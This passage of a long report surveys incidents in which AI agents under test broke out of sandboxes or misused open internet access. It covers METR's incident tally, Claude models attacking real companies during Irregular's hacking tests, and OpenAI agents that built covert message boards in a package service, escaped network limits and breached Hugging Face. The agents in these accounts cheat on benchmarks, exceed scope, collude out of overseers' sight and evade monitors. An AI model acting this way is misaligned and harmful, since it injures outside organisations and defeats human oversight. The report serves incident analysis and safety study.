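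Most of the details come from press reports, so the course of events is less certain than in the cases that Anthropic and AISI documented themselves. If the reports are right, neither the vendor nor Anthropic cut off the group's access during those two weeks. Different users could have done more harm, because Anthropic's filters for this release monitored cyber misuse but did not block it. Anthropic chose this so that vetted defenders could work freely. If the same settings applied in the vendor's environment, the filters would not have blocked an intruder either.

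Evaluators outside a company need similar access, often with fewer safeguards. Each contractor account and vendor system adds to the attack surface, however well the tester has isolated the agent, because a sandbox does not keep out a person who can reach the model directly.

### METR's 44 incidents

These cases became public because a company, an institute or a journalist chose to describe them. METR tried to assemble a broader record for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covers an assessment carried out in February and March. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. METR scored each for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Twenty-five incidents had elements of both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review.

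METR found no incident in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. It concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if somebody had applied it. But incidents that leave no trace are the least likely to enter such a collection, so this conclusion holds for the known incidents but may not hold for others.

These numbers cannot be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own capability evaluations, where it picked the most interesting examples from more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Two came anonymously from companies. The other 24 come from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. That imbalance probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how its models behave. The AI model Claude Opus 4.7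 graded the severity within each broad level, and seven of the incidents were its own.

METR excluded evaluations designed to provoke misaligned behaviour, so these incidents arose in ordinary capability tests or, for most of the public ones, probably in real use. They are therefore more relevant to a dangerous capability evaluation than tests in which the model was ordered to escape, as Mythos Preview was. Testers could expect some agents to overstep without being told to.

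### What testers could have concluded by June 2026

By June there was good public evidence that a misconfigured sandbox would not contain a strong model told to escape. AISI had reported in March that advanced models could reliably escape through common misconfigurations when prompted to, including the kind of exposed container controls that o1 had found in 2024. While building the benchmark used in that report, AISI also saw a model discover an escape route that its security-conscious designers had not intended. External tests of Mythos Preview added to this evidence. Testers therefore had reason to attack their own sandboxes before testing each new model, rather than rely on a design document or a statement in the prompt that the environment was closed.

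There was much less evidence on well-configured sandboxes. Mythos Preview had failed to break out of one, but Anthropic described the external results as lower bounds because the model's performance was still rising when it reached the token limit. Anthropic had also reported that the model could find zero-days in real software with little human guidance, and the barriers around a test are also software. Testers could reasonably have trusted a patched sandbox to contain that spring's models, but they had little basis for trusting it to contain the next generation.

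There was also a strong case for live monitoring. An email from the escaped agent had alerted Anthropic's researcher, and METR had judged that ordinary monitoring would catch every incident it knew of. As long as the agent cannot tell it is being watched, monitoring also has very little effect on the measurement, because it does not make the agent less capable.

Before the summer of 2026, there was no public case of an agent leaving a test without instructions to escape and breaking into a stranger's systems. GPT-4's testers had directed it to the worker, o1 had stayed on the test host, and Mythos Preview had been following an order when it got out. METR had warned, however, that it could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had missed or not reported, and there were in fact some. OpenAI had seen warning signs in its own systems in May and June. Anthropic's models had already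 got into outside systems, beginning with Claude Opus 4.6 in January, but the company discovered three of the cases only in July. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the company disclosed a fourth in September.

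## Anthropic and Irregular: tests wrongly connected to the internet

Irregular builds cyber tests for several of the largest AI developers. It is an Israeli company with 50 employees, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026). In seven runs of Irregular's tests between January and July 2026, Claude models got into real systems whose owners had not agreed to any test. Anthropic counts these runs as four incidents because the models attacked the same company in four of them. In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test environment, but by September it had concluded that its models had also behaved badly.

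### The set-up

Anthropic regularly ran these tests before releasing a model. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a typical job involves at least thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one other for comparison, and takes 48 to 72 hours. The problems arose in one of Irregular's most sophisticated sets of tests, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack on its own. Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

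The task was always capture the flag. In the prompt, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The prompt did not list the systems in scope or limit where Claude could look for the flag. But the machines did have internet access, so the only boundary the prompt described did not exist.

The models had their safety training but no classifiers or misuse monitoring. The tests ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data, which protected the company, but not outsiders, if an agent misbehaved.

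### The search through the transcripts

Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test. It found transcripts showing possible internet access the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them led to unauthorised access.

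To publish quickly, Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. One of the runs contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from model training and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2 per cent). Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

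The scan found the known incidents again, which is good evidence that it can detect similar ones. This is weaker evidence that it can detect other kinds of incident, partly because Claude did the second pass. Anthropic also tested one of its existing monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.8, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the agent's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The wider scan did catch that incident, but a Claude reviewer could make the same error elsewhere.

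### What the four models did

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, realised the task was now impossible and tried to end the run. A fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it looked for other routes to the flag and found a machine belonging to an outside organisation. It gained administrator access, collected more login credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. It treated the machine as part of the exercise and never considered in its reasoning whether it had permission. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

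Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its name was nearly identical to that of a company Irregular had invented for the scenario. In four runs, the model failed to get the flag from the intended target, looked elsewhere and found the real company's website. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user account and downloaded users' chat histories. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, since the name matched and the site was reachable. Knowing the target was real did not make the model stop in any of the four runs. The most aggressive run ended when the company's system stopped responding.

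Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, to get the fictional target to install it. Early in the run, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the scene was staged. It spent most of the session trying to get an account on the registry, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number.

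The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package. The harm would probably have been greater if ordinary users had installed the first package before PyPI removed it.

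The fourth model was an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target disappeared partway through the task because the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the public internet and ran experiments to find out whether it was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It then scanned about 9,000 possible targets and assumed that the machines near its original target belonged to other contestants. It broke into one organisation's systems, downloaded files and installed a way to control a machine remotely. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

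According to Anthropic's July report, the models used basic techniques against weak security, so the incidents are not evidence of exceptional hacking skill. Two of the agents went outside the test environment after their targets became unreachable, and Opus 4.7 did so after failing for a long time on a target that still worked. Mythos 5 reached the internet near the start of its run, so a failed target does not explain its behaviour.

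### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models that they had no internet access, so they had some reason to think that real systems were simulated. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three it then knew about, had stopped when it realised that its target was real. Even then, the company wrote that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have.

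A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the incidents as failures of both operational security and alignment. The full assessment followed in September and identified two recurring problems. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both in earlier models. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

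Much of the new evidence came from resampling, in which Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point in its transcript, changed what the model had just seen, and recorded what it did next. If a false belief fully explained Mythos 5's behaviour, strong evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. With the added evidence, the model said that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent. But it went on to act outside the sandbox about 45 per cent of the time with or without the added evidence.

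When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model therefore avoided the target when told it was real, but not when there was only a high chance that it was real. This is the strongest evidence against the July account, because correcting much of the false belief did not correct the behaviour.

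The evidence for biased reasoning is more mixed. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79 per cent of these results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real for only about 1 per cent of its actions. But Anthropic had not shown the copies its false statement that there was no internet access, and it had asked them directly whether the evidence looked real. These differences may explain some of the gap.

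A different test avoids the first of these problems. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it answered that they might up to 88 per cent of the time. The share fell to about 15 per cent by the 250th action and was near zero when the model published the package. The prompt stayed the same while signs of the real internet accumulated, so the prompt alone cannot explain the decline.

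Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time when Anthropic told it that the people running the test would not read its answer, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. This suggests the model held back some doubts, although Anthropic does not consider the effect large. The company also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, this text contained signs that the environment was real. These tools can produce false text, and Anthropic treats this evidence as inconclusive.

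The model also tended to continue with what it was already doing. When Anthropic reminded it that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90 per cent of reruns. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40 per cent. A warning at the start of a run that lasts many hours may therefore become less effective over time. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

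Opus 4.7's problem was instead that it did not check whether it had permission. When Anthropic asked it during the attack whether the company was real, it answered yes 89 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent of the time it said it had authorisation. But when Anthropic asked who had given that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always answered that it had no such authorisation.

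Resampling confirmed that permission affected Opus 4.7's behaviour more than realism did. In unmodified reruns, the model acted against the company's site about 69 per cent of the time. A record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A banner forbidding access cut the figure to about 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model read material without changing anything. An explicit note in the instructions cut it to zero. A clear statement of scope might therefore have prevented this attack, which supports part of the July account. However, the tests on Mythos 5 showed that such a statement may need repeating.

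The September findings made the research model's behaviour less reassuring than Anthropic had thought. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. It might still have stopped later, but its restraint in the original run was partly luck. However, when Anthropic gave the model a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to leave in the same way, but its command did not work. These cases suggest that providing a working exit, a simple operational fix, could prevent a good deal of misconduct.

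Newer models were not consistently better or worse. In Anthropic's simulation of the situation, the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 22 per cent for the older Opus 4.7 and 33 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1. The exact rates mean little, because the simulation software was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. But the gap between Mythos 5 and the others is large enough to suggest that Mythos 5 was unusual.

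Anthropic did not find a single cause. One possible factor is its choice between two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was trained with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot complete a task. The company released the version trained without them because staff found it much more usable and alignment tests showed only a small difference. It now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably made the model less safe. Another possible factor is that models do much of their training in simulations, which may make them too ready to assume that they are in one.

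Anthropic still believes, as it said in July, that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. But the July account's suggestion that false beliefs largely excused the models' behaviour no longer holds, most clearly for Mythos 5. Missing instructions, a broken exit or a vanished target explain more of what happened with the other three models, although none of them was careful enough. Anthropic was studying its own models, used other AI models to grade many of the results, and has examined the January incident only briefly.

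### Developer and vendor

In July, Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but its report does not explain what each company had assumed. In its August account, Irregular said that controlled internet access is sometimes essential to a realistic test, and promised a clearer process for agreeing on each test's set-up with customers. So perhaps Irregular had left a connection available that Anthropic thought was closed.

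Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a simpler explanation in November. He said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, that time pressure had contributed, and that Irregular had corrected the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, which cites Bloomberg. His account puts more of the fault on Irregular than the word "misunderstanding" does.

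Irregular's own report focuses on the real company whose name matched the one invented for the scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get confidential data. Irregular normally checks that an invented name does not belong to a real company or website, but it missed a little-known web address. It points out that the instructions included the target's internal addresses and did not direct the models to the real site, but giving an agent its target's address does not restrict it to that target.

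The report also traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario" and argues that the cases disclosed by different developers are not materially separate incidents. This does not fit Anthropic's account, in which each of the July incidents involved a different scenario and the fourth came from yet another challenge in the same environment. The matching name explains why Opus 4.7 chose its victim, but not the PyPI package or the research model's attack. The common factor in all four incidents is the open internet connection.

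Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also noted that Irregular gave three different explanations for the name clash: human oversight, an obscure address that its check had missed, and the risk that someone registers a new address later. One of Irregular's proposed remedies, rechecking names before each run, would solve only the last of these. The postmortem did not give the total number of incidents or the dates of the fixes, so outsiders could not check much of it.

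The same fault affected other developers. OpenAI learned from Irregular on 29 July that one of its models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Meta disclosed that an unreleased version of its Muse Spark 1.1 model had changed a website's database during a test in early July. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined to go into details when a reporter asked on 7 August whether other clients were affected.

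There was at least one more case, as Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular then said that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July. Irregular had written in its August report that it timed the report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented publicly.

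Constantin argues that because the agents shared a single misconfigured environment, the problem was mainly one of managing suppliers, not of four companies separately losing control of their models. The misconfiguration does explain how the agents reached the internet, but not why they behaved differently once they were there. Irregular wrote that the name-clash incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model's capabilities or behaviour. This is reasonable for hacking skill, since most advanced models could have exploited such a poorly protected site, but Anthropic's later experiments found large differences in behaviour between models.

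Irregular argues that such incidents are hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that are supposed to be there. This is a fair defence for missing the incidents in transcripts, but not for missing the open internet connection. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet before the runs would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

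Anthropic also had several chances to prevent or catch the incidents. It wrote the prompt without a clear scope, its harness contained the broken exit command, and it held the transcript of the January incident for months before finding it. In its August post, it admitted relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A company-wide security effort that began in April had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic's transcript review was generally automated, covered only a sample, and took place after the runs. It now requires outside testers to meet conditions for isolation and monitoring before they use unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

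Irregular made the error that opened the connection, but its customers could have checked the isolation themselves. Four large developers used the environment, and none of them publicly reported the fault before Anthropic's search in July. Irregular's chief technology officer, Omer Nevo, told Globes that the company had lost no clients over the incidents and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. Irregular has also promised a white paper on running such tests safely, but as of early November it had not announced a publication date.

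## OpenAI and Hugging Face: an isolated test that reached production systems

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, in containers with no direct internet connection. Its agents had to break out, unlike those in Irregular's tests, which reached the internet through a connection that somebody had left open. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and then took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. About one in twenty ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

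### One service that every container could reach

OpenAI used the same research system for training and evaluation. Each run got its own container with tools including a command line, Python and a browser. OpenAI set network limits separately. Some runs had no internet access, while others could read websites through a centrally controlled cache. Software packages came from Artifactory, JFrog's commercial package service, which OpenAI hosted on its own machines. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" and described package installation as the only network use it allowed.

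This design should have cut the agents off from the internet and, in most tests, from one another. But Artifactory, a package mirror, had the internet access that the containers lacked, and it stored files where agents in other containers could find them. Many workloads shared one login, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, explains that the service did not keep its users' activity separate. Agents could therefore leave notes for one another without hacking, but they had to exploit software flaws, some of them previously unknown, to reach the internet.

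OpenAI gave each run its own container, but the agents' notes also stayed in Artifactory after a run ended, until someone removed them. An agent could therefore use a method that another agent, sometimes running on a different model, had posted days earlier during a different test. OpenAI had not intended the runs to share information this way.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the sandbox. According to its technical report, the controls were meant to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, visits to forbidden destinations and network activity that nobody could trace to a model. The report does not list communication between agents as one of these risks. A test that looked only for routes out of the sandbox would not have found such communication.

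### Notes in the package service, May to July

Agents began to misuse Artifactory in training, well before the July tests. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which linked to material on Google Drive that the agent could not reach. The agent attacked Artifactory to try to get internet access. The attempt failed but left a file there. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note asking whether anyone had it. From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board.

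By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to help find a flaw that let them send internet requests through Artifactory. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload, which had web access through the cache, found six Hugging Face login tokens that users had accidentally exposed. They used the tokens to access those users' accounts and create a repository and a small relay program on the platform. This happened more than six weeks before the July intrusion, and OpenAI has no evidence that it was part of that intrusion.

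The research model began training in this environment on 11 June, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The model had access to Artifactory and to the messages earlier agents had left there. So the agents OpenAI tested in July came from a model trained with access to a working message board and an unintended route to the internet.

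On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator rights. They created an account that would survive their own runs, and within three days they could run commands on the service. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

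The activity continued for another week, until its volume caused an Artifactory outage late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found the unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable paths and stopped giving new workloads the shared login. They then rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and reported the flaw to JFrog. On 6 July the rebuilt service rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, so the repair had some effect. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

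### From the restart to Hugging Face

When OpenAI restarted, researchers launched at least tens of thousands of agents, according to METR, and some had enough budget to run for days. The earliest run that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July.

On 8 July, agents also built two new message boards, about five hours apart. The agent that started the second did not know about the first. It had concluded its task was impossible and asked others for ideas. The second board became the main one, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

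Agents first used their internet access to search for help with their tasks. On 9 July, they broke into an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal was using to run CyberGym, a benchmark related to ExploitGym. They looked for solutions left over from earlier runs and found none, but they now controlled a machine outside OpenAI's network, which they used to prepare and launch the attack on Hugging Face.

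On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in how Hugging Face processes datasets to read secrets from a production server. That afternoon, they used another flaw to run their own commands. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of machines that work as one system.

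Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR could not find out why, but thinks an external process killed them. The rest continued to take credentials and data until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved, so Hugging Face had to end the intrusion itself.

OpenAI and METR give somewhat different accounts of the agents' purpose. In July, OpenAI wrote that the models were trying to steal test solutions. METR read the board and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Most had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a check on how an agent got its flag, and they expected to fail that check.

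OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not include the check. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores. OpenAI's scorer would also have counted the cheating as skill.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face found the intrusion through a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used or who was running them.

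To work out what had happened, Hugging Face first gave its attack logs to leading commercial models. Safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. It estimated that the analysis took hours instead of days. It said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models, but advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

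Its full reconstruction, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, followed on 27 July and reports about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters of related activity. The actions run from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, although the attackers spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. The record starts earlier because it includes the agents' preparations, recovered from the logs of a code sandbox they were using.

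noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the actions down by day. There were 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on the last day. The busiest day thus averaged one action every 11 seconds. A human response team would struggle to follow an intrusion at that speed, particularly on a Saturday. Among its repairs, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

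The reconstruction covers only what Hugging Face could recover from its side. The company saw many short-lived sandboxes and described the attacker as a single autonomous agent. But the message board, which was on OpenAI's servers, showed that hundreds of agents had been dividing up the work.

### How far the agents got

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production workers, the server processes that handle datasets. They gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. Some private data ended up in public datasets on the platform, where others could have found it, although the agents had encrypted part of it.

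The agents also changed a private code repository and proposed merging the change, but it never reached released software. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published software was clean. When it disclosed the incident, it was still checking whether the agents had touched customer or partner data.

The agents had broken into a Modal customer's application, not Modal's own platform. They also stored stolen credentials and attack code in an account on a service that OpenAI does not name. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said that its agents had entered four outside accounts during the incident, each on a different service. They used one as a relay and one for storage, and only read data in the other two. They had entered a few more accounts during other evaluations.

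After losing access to Hugging Face, agents went further into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, they used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to take control of the machine hosting their container, and then gained administrator access to a research cluster. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool, which an intruder might be able to use to interfere with detection. They also opened entry points that may have exposed some internal infrastructure to internet traffic. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

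On the same day, agents running on a different unreleased model, a relative of Astra with different later-stage training, regained administrator rights over Artifactory. They used key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, so they did not have to find a new flaw. Agents on different models had already shared discoveries through the board, but in this case the knowledge passed to agents whose model was not involved in the original attack.

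The flaws the agents found in Artifactory also put its other users at risk until JFrog fixed them. JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight vulnerabilities (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*).

### Unsolved tasks and long runs

OpenAI later counted how often its models had solved each ExploitGym task. They had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47).

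An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible. METR cites an estimate from ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved through the intended flaw. If that is right, OpenAI's models must have found answers to some tasks in other ways. That could easily happen if the test did not check which flaw the agent had used.

Participation in the board also rose with reasoning effort, meaning how much text a model may generate on a problem. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more text than its customers can use, to find the upper limit of its models' abilities. The effects of difficulty and effort are hard to separate, because an agent with an unsolvable task keeps working after others have finished and so has more time to search its surroundings and find the board.

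The number of agents also mattered, because once one agent had started a message board, the others only had to find it. If each agent independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a board, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would do so is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86 per cent.

Training had probably made such behaviour more common. OpenAI reviewed one of the runs that produced the research model and found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses, especially when their normal tools failed. This sometimes earned them a reward. One agent, asked to recreate a program without seeing it, exploited a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original and received credit for a correct answer.

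The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also increased during training. OpenAI believes that the model learned from exercises with an official collaboration tool that cooperation was useful, and then cooperated where no such tool was available. This explanation fits the pattern, but OpenAI has not reported a comparison with a model trained without those exercises or rewards, so the size of the effect is unknown.

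The Claude models in Irregular's tests had some reason to think their targets were simulated, but many of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that they were attacking a real company and that this was probably outside their task. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that more than 90 per cent joined in. They tended to reason that the work would help the group. One agent held back because it thought the attack would do unauthorised harm to a real system. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission.

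Some agents refused to take part. A few called the activity unethical and left the board, and some took destructive steps to stop transfers of private data. Agents running the same models as the attackers could thus recognize that the attack was wrong, but too few did to stop it.

OpenAI describes the incident as "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The attack was certainly unusual in scale, but OpenAI's own timeline shows that the underlying behaviour was not unusual. Agents built a message board in May because of a missing file, and within about a day of the restart in July they had built two more, each by a new method. The cases are not fully independent, since the research model had trained while the earlier board existed, but they suggest that OpenAI should have expected the behaviour to return.

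### What each team at OpenAI knew

OpenAI had most of the necessary information before the attack, but no single team appears to have combined it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, security responders connected the board and the movement through the network to ExploitGym. On 5 July, the leaders of the outage response knew that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory but, by OpenAI's account, did not know that the board existed or understand why the communication mattered.

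The company has not explained in detail why the information failed to reach them. It admits weaknesses in escalation and adds that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This is plausible, because a security responder expects hacking from a hacking test and may not be alarmed by a network scan by ExploitGym agents. A researcher who sees an agent leave a note in a file store may take it for an odd attempt to cheat. Together, the two observations meant that agents were cooperating, had found ways around their network limits and had administrator rights over the service that connected them.

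Without that information, the leaders of the July response treated the incident mainly as a software compromise. They fixed the flaw and removed the exposed login. But Artifactory still connected every container to the internet and to the other agents, and the agents still had impossible tasks and tended to look for workarounds. If the leaders had known about the events of May, they would have had good reason to keep the tests switched off.

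All three security alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came at a weekend. OpenAI has not suggested that this affected its decisions, but it may help explain why a judgement made by on-call staff stood for a week.

Monitoring the agents' written reasoning could also have drawn attention to what they were planning. OpenAI had systems for this but did not run them on these evaluations. It believes that the current version of its monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved the monitor using lessons from this incident. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on 27 June the responders had decided not to stop the run.

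OpenAI also did not discover the attack on Hugging Face while it was going on. After Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it on 17 July as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, and that activity had played no part in the compromise of Hugging Face.

The agents acted faster than the responders. The monitoring tool raised that alert at 12:03 UTC. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, took control of the underlying machine at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

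The connection between the two incidents emerged on 20 July. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover that it was responsible.

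OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August differ slightly on the missed warnings. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", a phrase quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the blog post, it wrote that they "should have". "Should have" is fairer, at least for the period after 27 June, when the responders already knew that agents were using a shared service to communicate and move through the network.

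### Stopping the tests

By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in its research system. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. They at least initially cut off outbound network access for all research containers, and they required every workload to run in a small virtual machine. They then removed Artifactory from the container system, which closed the agents' main route out and the place where they communicated.

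Shutting down the model took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model itself and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family that was still running with little traffic. Finding every known copy thus took ten days from the alert, which suggests that OpenAI lacked a complete, up-to-date list of where the model was in use.

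The company also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold, and Axios reported that OpenAI had delayed the release of Astra. Some research resumed gradually under new controls, but OpenAI did not let even lower-risk cyber tests restart automatically.

OpenAI has since reversed the default behind the 27 June decision. For the most serious alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the June run would probably have stopped eight days before the outage response and two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, if the monitoring system had classed the alert as severe.

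## The UK AI Security Institute: a test with internet access by design

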